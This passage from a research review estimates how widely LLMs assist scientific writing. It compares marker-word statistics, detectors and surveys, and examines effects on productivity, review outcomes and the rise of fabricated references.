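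If the prediction is right, LLMs must have helped with at least 17% of the abstracts. They would have had to edit that many to produce the excess even if they added "these" to every abstract they edited. The true share is probably higher, because LLMs leave the word out of some abstracts they edit, and other edited abstracts would have contained it anyway.

The one-word formula from the Stanford method can correct for the abstracts that would have contained the word anyway. Let $\beta$ be the share of abstracts written with LLM help, $q$ the share of all abstracts that contain the word, $p_{\text{human}}$ the share of unassisted abstracts that contain it, and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ the share of assisted ones. Then

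$$\beta = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}$$

The Stanford team needed examples of LLM writing to find $p_{\text{LLM}}$. Holzwarth and colleagues don't, because it can't be more than 1. Putting 1 in its place makes the denominator as large as possible and the result as small as possible:

$$\beta \;\geq\; \frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} = \frac{0.17}{0.67} \approx 25\%$$

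One common word, "these", is enough to raise the minimum from 17% to 25%. The 25% figure depends on a prediction of how often people writing without LLMs would have used the word. If they would have used it in 36% of abstracts, the minimum would be 22%.

### From a minimum to an estimate

The minimum would equal the true share if every LLM-assisted text contained the word. No single word is that common in LLM writing, but a set of words can come close if a text needs to contain only one of them to count.

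Suppose LLMs helped with half of all papers, and each marker word appears in 5% of unassisted papers and 25% of assisted ones. If the words occur independently, larger sets give these results:

| Words in the set | Unassisted papers with at least one | Assisted papers with at least one | All papers with at least one | Frequency gap | Tighter minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% | 15% | 10 points | 11% |
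| 10 | 40% | 94% | 67% | 27 points | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 99.7% | 82% | 18 points | 50% |

With a set of 20 words, the tighter minimum is almost equal to the true share. The frequency gap never exceeds 28 points, no matter how many words are in the set, because a larger set also matches more papers written without AI.

If the word list is long enough, nearly all papers containing none of its words were written without AI assistance, so the estimate is how much rarer those papers have become than expected. Holzwarth and colleagues used a list of 251 words to compare countries. The share of PMC papers containing none of those words fell from 17% in 2022 to 5% in 2025, a drop of about 70%, or 68% after allowing for the earlier trend. The list they chose for the main analysis gives 77% for 2025.

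A set of marker words can also be too large. If almost every paper contained at least one of them even before ChatGPT, too few papers without them would be left to measure. The team sorted its 379 marker words by frequency and tried 19 cutoffs, each including more of the common words. It discarded any cutoff that gave a standard error above 2.5 points, then used the highest of the remaining minimums as its estimate. For abstracts in December 2025, the 200 rarest words gave a minimum of 11%, while the chosen set gave 68%.

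To test the procedure, the team simulated 100,000 texts from before LLMs and 100,000 from afterward, with 500 marker words that LLMs used 1.5 to 6 times as often as people did. The estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true share of LLM-assisted texts in the later group, whatever that share was.

The simulation confirms that the arithmetic works, but it was easier than the real task. It used the correct rates for human writing, so it didn't test the straight-line prediction of those rates. Its words also occurred independently of one another. The estimate for real papers could be too low, because an LLM may have changed a few sentences without adding any marker words. It will be too high if people's own use of those words has grown faster than it did before 2023.

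That second error could be large, because the estimate depends on the small group of papers that contain none of the listed words. For the 251-word list, the predicted share of such papers in 2025 without LLMs was 17%, and the observed share was 5%, a fall of 71%. If the prediction had been 13%, the fall would have been 62%, so a 4-point change in the prediction would change the estimate by 9 points.

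### Why did the same group report 13.5% and then 31%?

Kobak and González-Márquez had already estimated LLM use in biomedical abstracts in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*. Their team searched PubMed abstracts for words that had suddenly become more common and found the 379 style words that the newer paper reused. They concluded that LLMs had helped with at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024, while the newer paper gives 31% for abstracts from the same year.

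The estimates differ mainly because 13.5% is a frequency gap and 31% comes from the tighter calculation. In the example with invented numbers, the gap was at most slightly more than half the true share, so a difference of this size is unsurprising. The two figures don't conflict, because 13.5% is a minimum.

The two studies also used different abstracts. The newer one covers only open-access papers with separate introduction, methods, results and discussion sections, and fewer than a quarter of the papers in the PMC download met its requirements. So the change of method may not explain the whole difference.

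*90%的生物医学论文有AI辅助迹象* (Wang, 2026), a *China Science Daily* article on the study, reports that Kobak also doubted the new figures. He first thought the team had made a mistake and accepted the result only after repeated checks.

### Siler's and Gray's estimates

Siler built a list of 228 words that became much more common after 2022 and scored each article by how often it used them. According to Holzwarth and colleagues, Siler then based the estimate on how much the distributions of scores from before and after 2022 overlapped. They object that this method works only if human and LLM-assisted articles never have the same score.

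For example, suppose 10% of articles had a high score before ChatGPT, and 70% of LLM-assisted articles have one. If half of all articles are now assisted, 40% will have a high score. That is 30 points more than before, so the estimate would be 30% when the true share is 50%. The estimate is too low because many assisted articles have low scores and look the same as the older ones.

The criticism is sound, so 57% is probably too low for the articles Siler studied. The correct figure isn't necessarily 77%, because the two studies cover different subjects and publishers.

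Gray (2025), in *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing*, got a much lower figure for 2024, about 12% of articles. He searched the full text of articles in Dimensions, a database that covers all disciplines, and counted those that contained at least two of eight words: "additionally", "crucial", "valuable", "invaluable", "methodically", "noteworthy", "pivotal" and "strategically". Between 2017 and 2022, this count never grew by more than 11.5% in a year. Two more years of growth at that rate would have produced 848,699 articles in 2024, but the search found 1,580,170. Dividing the surplus of 731,471 by the total number of articles that year gives the 12%.

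As a check, Gray repeated the calculation with "red", "blue" and "yellow", which there is no reason to expect LLMs to favor. The surplus was 0.6% for articles with at least one of these words and slightly below zero for those with two. This makes it unlikely that the main result comes from a change in how much full text the database holds.

Gray's 12% is a cautious minimum. It assumes that without LLMs the words would have kept spreading at their fastest earlier rate, and it leaves out every assisted article that contains fewer than two of the eight words. The tighter formula would raise it only to about 14%, because the main problem is the assisted articles the search misses. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2026), which followed 12 LLM-associated terms through six databases, shows that choosing different words can easily change the result. Gray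 notes that in 2024 the excess for variants of "underscore" alone was around 16% of full-text papers.

The amount of text matters even more. When Gray ran the same two-word search on titles and abstracts, the surplus fell from 12% to 1.4%. An abstract is short, so it will often contain fewer than two marker words even if an LLM wrote it.

### Do longer papers distort the results?

A longer paper is more likely to contain any given word. If papers are getting longer, a method that only checks whether a word appears could overestimate LLM use.

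Saad and Ting found evidence of this problem in astronomy. They applied Holzwarth's method to the full text of astronomy papers and got 47% for 2025. When they repeated the calculation with ten neutral words, such as "galaxy", "observed" and "temperature", they got 51%, although the answer should have been close to zero. The median length of the text had grown from about 4,500 words in 2015 to 6,400 in 2025.

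This is a serious objection to the full-paper figures of 77% and 89%. Holzwarth and colleagues don't report the same check for biomedical papers, whose length may have changed differently, so the size of any error there is unknown. But they also estimated LLM use from 255-word extracts, which longer papers can't affect in the same way. By December 2025, 68% of the extracts from discussion sections showed signs of LLM use. Any paper with such an extract is LLM-assisted, so even if the 89% figure is wrong, the share of papers with LLM help should be at least 68%, as long as the prediction of human word use is right.

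Saad and Ting's own method is to count how often 38 marker words appear relative to a paper's length. They estimated the human rate from papers posted before 2020 and the LLM-assisted rate partly from 392 papers whose authors had disclosed using an LLM. These disclosed papers are valuable because they show how scientists actually use LLMs, whereas the Stanford team had to choose a prompt without knowing whether it was typical.

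Saad and Ting collected 207,111 papers from 2015 to mid-2026. They estimated that 54% of the papers from 2025 showed signs of LLM assistance, with a statistical range of 46% to 62%. Their assumptions affect the estimate more than statistical error does. If human use of the marker words had stopped growing in 2020, the estimate would be 80%. If authors who disclose LLM use have twice as many marker words in their papers as those who don't, it would rise by 22 percentage points. None of the versions that Saad and Ting tried gave an estimate below 36%.

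### Computer science since the Stanford study

The closest thing to an update of the Stanford figures comes from Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*. They ran two methods on computer science abstracts from arXiv. One was the adjective-based version of the Stanford method, and the other was Pangram, the commercial detector that She used on biomedical journals. They separated reviews, surveys and position papers from other research:

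| Papers and method | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Other research, Stanford method | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Other research, Pangram | 2.7% | 23.3% |
| Reviews, surveys and position papers, Stanford method | 12.9% | 28.2% |
| Reviews, surveys and position papers, Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% |

The Stanford figures in this table already include a correction for false positives, which were 13.1% for reviews and 1.9% for other research. After a similar correction, the Stanford team's own estimate for September 2024 was 19% to 20%. The old method therefore suggests that LLM use in computer science hardly grew in the following year, while Pangram's figure for other research rose more than eightfold from 2023 to 2025. The most likely explanation is that the old method was missing text from newer models, although the two versions of the method also differ in other ways.

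Huang and colleagues have more recent data. They trained their detector on passages from papers written before ChatGPT, paired with replacements that 15 LLMs wrote after seeing the rest of the paper. They set it to flag about one in 10,000 human-written passages, then applied it to arXiv papers that contain a mathematical proof. The computer science papers in their sample are therefore more theoretical than the field as a whole.

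In September 2024, the detector flagged 5.8% of computer science prose passages. The Stanford estimate for abstracts that month was 22.5% of sentences, so the detector seems to apply a much stricter standard. By August 2026 it was flagging 40.8% of passages, almost twice the Stanford estimate for 2024. The samples differ, but this is strong evidence that LLMs now write or rewrite far more of the text in computer science papers than they did in 2024.

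The flagged share peaked at 47.6% in May 2026 and then fell by 7 percentage points, too large a drop to be chance. *MELD* (2026), a paper on another detector, reports an even larger fall in arXiv's artificial intelligence category, from 47% in January to 30% in June. The detectors are probably missing more AI-written text, although scientists may instead have started using LLMs less. Huang's detector caught fewer than half of the prose passages written by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, the two newest models in the tests. As scientists move to newer models, the flagged share can fall even while LLM use rises.

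The highest figure for computer science comes from an independent developer who runs a detection website. The developer scanned the full text of 12,750 arXiv papers, and the detector flagged 65% of the computer science papers from the 12 months to July 2026 (unslop, 2026). The sample had about 300 papers per field for that period, so the margin of error is 5 to 6 percentage points. The developer used the first version of each paper to keep later revisions out of the older data. The detector was set to flag 0.4% of papers from before ChatGPT.

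These are sensible precautions, but the scan is weaker evidence than the academic studies. The developer posted it on the forum Hacker News as dopamine_daddy (2026), where one reader called the explanation of the detector's calibration close to uninterpretable. Another pointed out that pre-ChatGPT papers are an imperfect control because language and research topics change.

### How much of the difference is real growth?

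The studies disagree partly because they count different things:

| Study | Period | Corpus | Text examined | What is counted | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | September 2024 | arXiv computer science | Abstracts | Sentences | Mixture model | 22.5% |
| *Delving into LLM-assisted writing* | 2024 | PubMed | Abstracts | Abstracts | Frequency gap | At least 13.5% |
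| Gray | 2024 | Dimensions | Full text | Papers | Surplus over earlier growth | At least 12% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | PMC | Abstracts | Abstracts | Sets of marker words | 31% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | 2024 | PMC | Four main sections | Papers | Sets of marker words | 52% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | December 2025 | PMC | Four main sections | Papers | Sets of marker words | 89% |
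| Siler | 2025 | Four publishers | Full text | Papers | Overlap of word-use scores | 57% |
| Saad and Ting | January–June 2026 | arXiv astronomy | Main sections | Papers | Mixture model | 87% |
| Elazar and Antoniak | 2025 | arXiv computer science, without reviews | Abstracts | Flagged abstracts | Pangram | 23.3% |
| Huang and colleagues | January–August 2026 | arXiv computer science, papers with proofs | One prose passage per paper | Flagged passages | Own detector | 42.5% |
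| unslop | 12 months to July 2026 | arXiv computer science | Full text | Flagged papers | Own detector | 65% |

The most reliable evidence of growth comes from studies that applied one method to several years. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimate rose from 52% to 77% in PMC and from 20% to 54% in astronomy. Siler's rose from 36% to 57%, and Huang's for computer science rose from 4.3% to 21.3%. These studies use different words, detectors and papers, so a shared error is unlikely to explain all four increases.

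The biomedical figures, which range from 13.5% to 89%, also depend heavily on definitions. Using a different method and a different set of abstracts raises the estimate from 13.5% to 31%. Measuring full papers instead of abstracts raises it to 52% for the same year. Only the remaining 37 points, about half of the total increase, come from growth between 2024 and December 2025.

Estimates for the same archive and year can differ by a factor of two or three, depending on whether they count papers, extracts or sentences. Holzwarth estimates that 52% of PMC papers from 2024 were AI-assisted, compared with 35% of 255-word extracts from discussion sections and 30% of those from introductions. Liu and colleagues estimated 17% to 20% of sentences for the same archive. A paper counts if an LLM helped with any part of it, so the share of papers should be the highest of these figures.

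Estimates also differ because most detectors look for text that reads as if an LLM wrote it. In astrophysics, unslop flagged only 10.7% of papers from the year to July 2026, although Saad and Ting estimated that well over half of astronomy papers from that period had LLM help. Almost all the authors in their sample who disclosed LLM use said they used it for grammar, clarity or other language editing. A paper with a few polished paragraphs can contain some LLM vocabulary without looking machine-written as a whole.

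A low figure can also mean that the detector works poorly in a particular field. For example, unslop flagged only 0.7% of mathematics papers, and its developer warns that poor detection may be the reason. Huang and colleagues, whose detector was designed for mathematical writing, flagged 23.1% of mathematics prose passages and 17.6% of proofs in August 2026. Mathematics had the least LLM text in the Stanford study, but LLM use in the field no longer looks rare.

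It is less clear how much of the newer text goes beyond polishing. Huang and colleagues trained another set of detectors to separate AI-polished passages from AI-generated ones. In recent arXiv papers, these classified up to 31.1% of a month's passages as AI-generated and at most 1.1% as AI-polished. The team suggests that scientists now commonly do more than polish their text with LLMs. However, the team's training examples of polishing were passages that an LLM had rewritten only once, so text revised over several rounds could be classified as AI-generated even if every idea and the first draft were the author's own. The detectors also misclassified many lightly polished passages as human writing, so the 1.1% is too low.

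### Which sections of biomedical papers had the most?

Holzwarth and colleagues estimated LLM use separately for each section of the papers. A long section offers more opportunities to use an LLM, so they also compared extracts of 255 words, about the length of a typical abstract. These are their estimates for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Whole section | 255-word extract |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
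| Introduction | 63% | 59% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Results | 58% | 46% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Four main sections together | 89% | 40% |

In extracts of equal length, signs of LLM use were about twice as common in discussion sections as in methods sections. This matches the Stanford results for computer science, where summaries and interpretation had more LLM text than technical descriptions.

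The methods section also has the largest difference between the two columns. More than half of methods sections showed signs of LLM use somewhere, but only a third of random extracts from them did. Authors therefore seem to have used LLMs for only some passages of the methods.

The estimate for random extracts, in the bottom row, was only 40%, compared with 89% for whole papers. If LLMs had rewritten every assisted paper from start to finish, the two estimates should have been nearly equal. The 40% may be too low, because some short passages of LLM text contain no marker words, but the large difference suggests that many papers were only partly LLM-assisted.

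### Do surveys of researchers agree?

Surveys offer a check that doesn't depend on vocabulary. In an overview of earlier research, Holzwarth and colleagues list three surveys from mid-2023 in which 20% to 22% of respondents reported using LLMs to refine text or help write manuscripts. The estimate for PMC papers from that year was 19%.

The results for 2024 vary more because the surveys covered different uses. In a survey of 816 researchers that ran from November 2023 to April 2024, 50% had used LLMs to fix grammar or rephrase text, and 21% to draft paragraphs from ideas. In another survey, of 1,043 researchers, 40% used AI for help with translation and 38% for proofreading and editing. But among 2,021 authors in the Scopus database, only 16% to 18% reported using it for each of drafting, proofreading and translation. The 52% estimate for PMC papers is higher than any of these.

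In July and August 2025, 71% of respondents to a survey by the publisher Wiley said they used AI for writing assistance, close to the PMC estimate of 77% for that year. Holzwarth and colleagues regard this as good agreement and suggest that some respondents may not have admitted to using LLMs. But only 341 to 557 people answered the relevant questions, and people interested in AI may have been more likely to take part.

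Surveys count people and the PMC study counts papers, so their percentages shouldn't match exactly. Most biomedical papers have several authors, and one of them is enough to leave LLM wording in the text. If five authors each had an independent 20% chance of using an LLM on a paper, at least one of them would use an LLM on 67% of their papers. But someone who used an LLM for one paper out of ten would count as a user in most surveys. Surveys therefore support the finding that LLM use became common very quickly, but they can't show whether the true share of papers in 2025 was closer to 57% or 77%.

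## Does AI-assisted writing make the science worse?

Many more papers cite nonexistent work now than before ChatGPT, and polished writing has become a less reliable sign of good research. But nobody has shown that AI-assisted papers are worse on average. The Stanford study can't settle the question because it measured only text. Liang and colleagues left open how papers with a lot of LLM text compare with others in accuracy, originality and citations.

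### Do authors produce more papers with an LLM?

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyzed 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, an archive for the social sciences, law and the humanities. They left out arXiv papers on AI so that the boom in AI research wouldn't look like an effect of LLMs.

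The team used the Stanford method to classify individual papers, which Liang and colleagues had chosen not to do. For each archive, it took human word rates from abstracts posted between January and October 2022, and LLM word rates from GPT-3.5's rewrites of those abstracts. It then estimated α for each abstract posted after ChatGPT's release and counted the paper as LLM-assisted if α was above 10%. An abstract has only a few sentences, so these estimates are much less reliable than one for a whole month of papers. They agree fairly well with GPTZero, a commercial detector, with a correlation of 0.64 on a sample of arXiv papers, where 1 is perfect agreement.

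The team dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the month of their first LLM-assisted paper. It compared the change in each adopter's output after that month with the change for authors who never posted such a paper. It excluded the adoption month because every adopter posted at least one paper then.

| Archive | Increase in output relative to non-adopters | Extra papers per year | Average papers per author in 2022 |
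|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 36.2% | 0.83 | 2.38 |
| bioRxiv | 52.9% | 0.66 | 1.65 |
| SSRN | 59.8% | 0.55 | 1.83 |

The percentages come from the team's main model and the counts of extra papers come from a simpler one, so the columns don't match exactly. Output rose most for authors who probably write in a second language. On bioRxiv, it rose by 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

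Part of the increase may come from the choice of comparison group. Someone who posted papers in 2022 and then left research could never count as an adopter, so the comparison group includes people whose output fell to zero. That would make adopters look more productive even if LLMs had no effect. Detection errors could shrink the measured increase, because LLM users the detector missed would raise the comparison group's output. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect.

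The detector also checks only abstracts, so it misses authors who used an LLM only in other parts of the paper, and it probably misses those who edited the LLM's text heavily. The team built it from GPT-3.5's rewrites, so it may work less well on text from newer models. The results were similar when the team used an older version of GPT-3.5 or Meta's Llama 2, but that doesn't show how well the detector handles newer models. The data end in June 2024, before LLMs could do long stretches of research work by themselves, so the effect on output may be larger now.

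### Is polished writing still a good sign?

More papers would be welcome if they were as good as before. To look at quality, Kusumegi and colleagues compared how complex an abstract's language was with what happened to the paper afterward. Their measure is a standard readability formula with its sign reversed:

$$\text{complexity} = 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 206.835$$

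Longer sentences and longer words both raise the score. For example, replacing "use" with "utilize" five times in a 100-word abstract adds ten syllables, which raises the score by about 8.5 points.

The team used publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024 as a proxy for the merit of preprints from 2023 onward. Papers with more complex abstracts were more likely to be published if they showed no sign of LLM use, but less likely if they were LLM-assisted. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference, and when it counted promotional words instead of measuring complexity. The reversal was much weaker for sentence length alone, so vocabulary seems to explain most of it.

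Sophisticated prose used to take skill and effort, and people who put effort into their writing often put it into their research too. Now anyone can get such prose from an LLM in seconds, so the old link between sophisticated prose and good research would disappear.

That doesn't explain why the link reversed. Perhaps authors who leave most of the writing to an LLM also tend to do weaker research. But reviewers may also mark papers down for sounding like ChatGPT, as some of Lepp and Smith's interviewees admitted. In that case, using an LLM would hurt a paper's chances even if the research were just as good. Kusumegi and colleagues conclude that complex LLM language "often disguises weak scientific contributions", which goes further than their evidence, because they measured reviewers' decisions and scores, which the prose could have influenced.

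One journal's records point in the same direction. In *More Versus Better* (2026), the AI task force of *Organization Science*, a management journal, analyzed 6,957 submissions from January 2021 to February 2026. It reports that submissions rose by 42% after ChatGPT's release while writing quality fell, and that AI-generated writing accounts for nearly all of both changes. Submissions with more AI text had weaker prose and higher rejection rates, according to The Brighter Side of News' *AI is flooding peer review*.

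The evidence from published papers is more favorable. In *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026) classified 69,209 papers on health informatics, the use of computing in health care, as LLM-assisted or not. The LLM-assisted papers were cited at least as often as the others in their first two years, and their journals had higher impact factors on average, a measure of how often a journal's papers are cited. Gray found that 2023 papers with LLM marker words were still cited more than average, though by a slightly smaller margin than in earlier years.

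These results can be consistent with the decline at *Organization Science* because journals reject many weak manuscripts before they reach a database of published papers. The rejected manuscripts still take up reviewers' time. Citations are also a crude measure of quality, since they depend on a paper's topic and journal. Feng and colleagues say their findings don't prove that LLM-assisted papers contain better science.

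### Do LLM users cite different work?

Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers shifted slightly away from citing famous papers after adopting LLMs. This runs against the concern that LLMs might steer researchers toward those papers, which appear most often in the text the models learn from. The works researchers cited after adoption were about four and a half months newer and had slightly fewer citations of their own. Researchers were also 11.9% more likely to cite books, though that effect wasn't statistically significant on SSRN.

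The team also ran a test that doesn't depend on detecting LLM text. In February 2023, Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing, while Google made no comparable change. The team used 246 million visits to arXiv papers to compare people who came from Bing with people who came from Google. After the chatbot's launch, Bing users opened books 26.3% more often relative to Google users, and the works they opened were about two months newer. The team couldn't tell which Bing users had used the chatbot, so any effect on those who did was probably larger.

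A wider choice of sources doesn't necessarily make research more original. Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, studied about two million biomedical papers with a measure called the disruption index:

$$CD = \frac{N_i - N_j}{N_i + N_j}$$

$N_i$ is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, and $N_j$ is the number that cite the paper and at least one of its references. If $N_i$ is 7 and $N_j$ is 3, the index is 0.4. A high score is supposed to mean that the paper has replaced the work it built on.

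Before 2023, authors' papers with more AI-style text scored about the same as their other papers on the disruption index, or lower. From 2023 onward, they scored higher. A simpler explanation than greater originality is that LLM users may cite less familiar work. Later authors would then be less likely to cite the same work, which would lower $N_j$ and raise the index. Yan and Ni also warn that the index doesn't directly measure creativity or scientific value.

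### How many references are fabricated?

The clearest evidence of harm comes from references to papers that don't exist. An LLM can make up a plausible title, attach the names of real researchers and format the entry correctly. Such references are a form of hallucination, in which an LLM presents false statements as fact.

*Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reports an audit of 2,471,758 biomedical papers in PMC from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. The team compared each reference's title with the title registered under its PubMed identifier, a number unique to each paper. When the titles didn't match, the team filtered out formatting errors and searched four databases for the title given in the reference. They classified the reference as fabricated if no database contained that title.

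Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 were fabricated, and they appeared in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one is still small but rose quickly:

| Period | Papers with a fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Three reviewers checked 500 of the system's results and found that 91% of what it flagged was correct. The check couldn't measure how many fabricated references the system missed.

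The audit probably missed most fabricated references. A paper that doesn't exist has no identifier of its own, so the audit could catch a fabricated reference only if it carried another paper's identifier. The team excluded the 23% of references without an identifier, and fabricated references are most likely to be among those.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, avoided this problem by searching for titles alone. They checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv, SSRN and a 10% sample of PMC. Some real references are untraceable because of typos or gaps in the databases, so the team measured how far the untraceable share had risen above its pre-ChatGPT level. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PMC, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these archives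 would have gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

For PMC, that rate is about twenty times what the *Lancet* audit implies. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and checked an average of 39 references per paper, which gives a rate of about 0.013%. The exclusion of references without identifiers could explain much of the gap. The higher rate could also be somewhat inflated if authors now cite more real work that the databases don't cover.

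#### Are LLMs responsible?

Topaz and colleagues link the errors to LLMs only through timing. The steepest increase began in mid-2024, about when papers written with ChatGPT's help would have started to appear in large numbers after peer review. The team didn't measure LLM use in the affected papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the team also considers whether the increase could come from paper mills, which sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, or from changes in which journals PMC includes.

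Zhao and colleagues have stronger evidence. They estimated LLM use in arXiv abstracts with a method like Stanford's and found more fabricated references in subfields with more LLM text, with a correlation of 0.44. Individual papers with higher estimated LLM use also had more fabricated references. Inexperience could explain part of this pattern, because new researchers may rely more on LLMs and know less of the literature. But it can't easily explain why untraceable references were stable for years and then surged in all four archives.

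The timing suggests that fabricated references come mainly from using LLMs to find sources, rather than to polish text. LLM-style writing spread rapidly in 2023, but fabricated references rose fastest from mid-2024, as chatbots gained search functions and research tools that compile references automatically.

Few of the affected papers have mostly invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to 10% of references were untraceable rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were untraceable rose by only 0.1 points. In the *Lancet* audit, 2,564 of the 2,810 affected papers had only one or two fabricated references. One of the extreme cases is a 2025 surgery paper in which 18 of the 30 references the team could check were fabricated.

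Fabricated references were more common in papers by small teams and less experienced authors. On arXiv, last authors whose papers contained fabricated references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than comparable authors. They had largely closed that gap by 2025, so at least some of the growth in output seems to come from people who don't check their references.

Peer review rarely removes fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references to their published versions and estimated that 85.3% of the fabricated references were still there. Fabricated references also appear in papers at conferences whose participants study LLMs. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined papers from three major language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found fabricated references in nearly 300. Half of those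 papers were from the most recent conference.

A fabricated reference doesn't make a paper's own results wrong, but it shows that nobody on the team looked up the source. It is also the easiest citation error to detect. An LLM can also cite a real paper for a claim that paper doesn't contain, and neither audit measured this kind of error.

### Have whole fields changed?

Bekkerman and colleagues looked for broader damage in 2.5 million full papers from computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. For each field, they tested whether yearly trends from 2015 to 2025 changed direction in 2022. The trends in the frequency of some words clearly changed, but most other trends continued.

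The researchers measured vocabulary diversity as the share of distinct words in a moving window of 50 words. Its trend did not change statistically significantly in any of the five fields. The density of scientific terms kept rising in all five, whereas we would expect it to fall if LLMs were filling papers with vague prose.

To compare topics, the team drew random pairs of papers from each year and measured how much their vocabularies differed, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The average hardly changed in mathematics and physics. In computer science it has been falling since 2015, as more researchers moved into areas such as deep learning, but the fall has slowed slightly since 2021. In health and life sciences it seemed to fall faster after 2022, but much of this came from standard passages about licensing, software and authors' contributions. Most of the decline disappeared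 when the team removed 105 common phrases of that kind.

Papers also became more uniform in structure, with no abrupt change in the trend in 2022. The share of computer science papers that follow a standard order of abstract, introduction, related work, conclusion and references grew from 25% to 55% over the decade.

There were a few exceptions. The number of authors per paper began to grow faster in computer science papers from Asia, and reference lists began to grow faster in the health and life sciences. Bekkerman and colleagues suggest that biomedical researchers may have started using LLMs to search the literature, which would also fit the increase in fabricated references.

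This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the quality of scientific writing, but the test covers only three yearly averages after 2022. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated that LLMs had helped with just 19% of biomedical papers in 2023, so the first of those years could show little effect. The team limits its conclusion to the situation so far and calls the speed at which LLMs are entering research "concerning".

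### Could averages hide the damage?

A field's average can stay the same while a minority of papers get much worse. None of Bekkerman's measures would change noticeably if 1% of papers contained wrong results, because a paper with wrong results can still use normal vocabulary and have the usual sections.

Even the measure of topic diversity would miss a large increase in near-copies. Suppose a field published 100,000 papers in a year and each had one near-copy among the others. That would make 50,000 matching pairs out of about five billion possible ones, or one in 100,000. The team compared scientific terms in a sample of 100,000 pairs per year, so the sample would contain about one match.

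Searching for close matches gives a different result. *More of the same?* (Doron-Arad and Mossel, 2026) compared each paper on eight topics, from astrophysics to psychology, with a sample of work from the previous five years. It looked for passages that had similar meaning and shared several distinctive terms, but no five consecutive words. These passages made up an average of 0.43% of the text from 2015 to 2020 and 1.34% in 2025, when a quarter of papers had at least one. The comparison sample was the same size every year, so the growth of the literature can't explain the increase.

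Some of the repetition is in ideas as well as wording. An LLM classified 139 of the matching pairs in 2025 as making essentially the same scientific point, compared with about 26 a year from 2015 to 2020. One paper cited the other in only about 5% of all the matching pairs.

The increase began in 2021, so LLMs can't have started it. They may have accelerated it, but Doron-Arad and Mossel didn't measure LLM use in the papers and don't claim to know the cause. The repeated passages are also a very small part of the text, and a paper can describe a new result in familiar language.

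Problems may also be concentrated in the papers with the most LLM text. *MELD* sorted ICLR submissions into ten equal groups by how AI-written their abstracts looked. The acceptance rate was about the same in nine groups and lower only in the group that looked most AI-written. If that pattern is typical, a comparison of all AI-assisted papers with all others would find little difference, because most of the assisted papers would be about as good as the rest. As with the *Science* study, though, reviewers may have reacted to the style.

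### Do readers prefer LLM-assisted text?

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk tested how readers react to AI-edited text. They took passages from 2022 papers on language technology and asked GPT-3.5 to improve them, using ten prompts based on what colleagues and students said they used for their own writing. Twenty researchers in the field then compared the originals with the edited versions. Each judged 20 pairs without being told which version was which, and two people judged each pair.

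The readers found the LLM versions somewhat clearer, but hardly more trustworthy. On a scale where 0 meant no preference and 2 the strongest preference for the LLM version, the averages were 0.44 for clarity, 0.25 for how exciting the text was, 0.12 for authenticity and 0.08 for trustworthiness. The trustworthiness result could be due to chance.

Miletić and Falk interviewed five of the readers afterward, and these five were generally negative about LLM writing. They had used signs such as repetitive wording and bullet points to guess which texts came from an LLM, but weren't very sure of their guesses. Their attitudes don't fit the group's ratings, which suggests that people may dislike the idea of LLM text more than the text itself, though five people are too few to say how common that is.

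The comparison also somewhat favored the LLM. Miletić and Falk chose the 200 pairs by hand and removed those with obvious LLM errors, which a careless author might have left in. The readers judged how the passages read, not whether the LLM had preserved their meaning. GPT-3.5 often deleted references when asked to improve a text, so a passage could become easier to read while losing the evidence for its claims.

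## What do journals require, and do authors disclose?

Most publishers now require authors to declare at least some uses of AI, but very few authors do. Liang and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen computer science papers posted to arXiv in February 2024 and found that only 2 included a disclosure of LLM use in the writing.

With a sample of only 200 papers, the true disclosure rate in computer science that month could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3.6%. Even 3.6% is far below the LLM use the team measured. It estimated that LLMs had modified 17.5% of sentences in that month's abstracts, or about 15% after subtracting false positives. At least 15% of abstracts should therefore contain modified text, which would be about 30 of the 200 papers.

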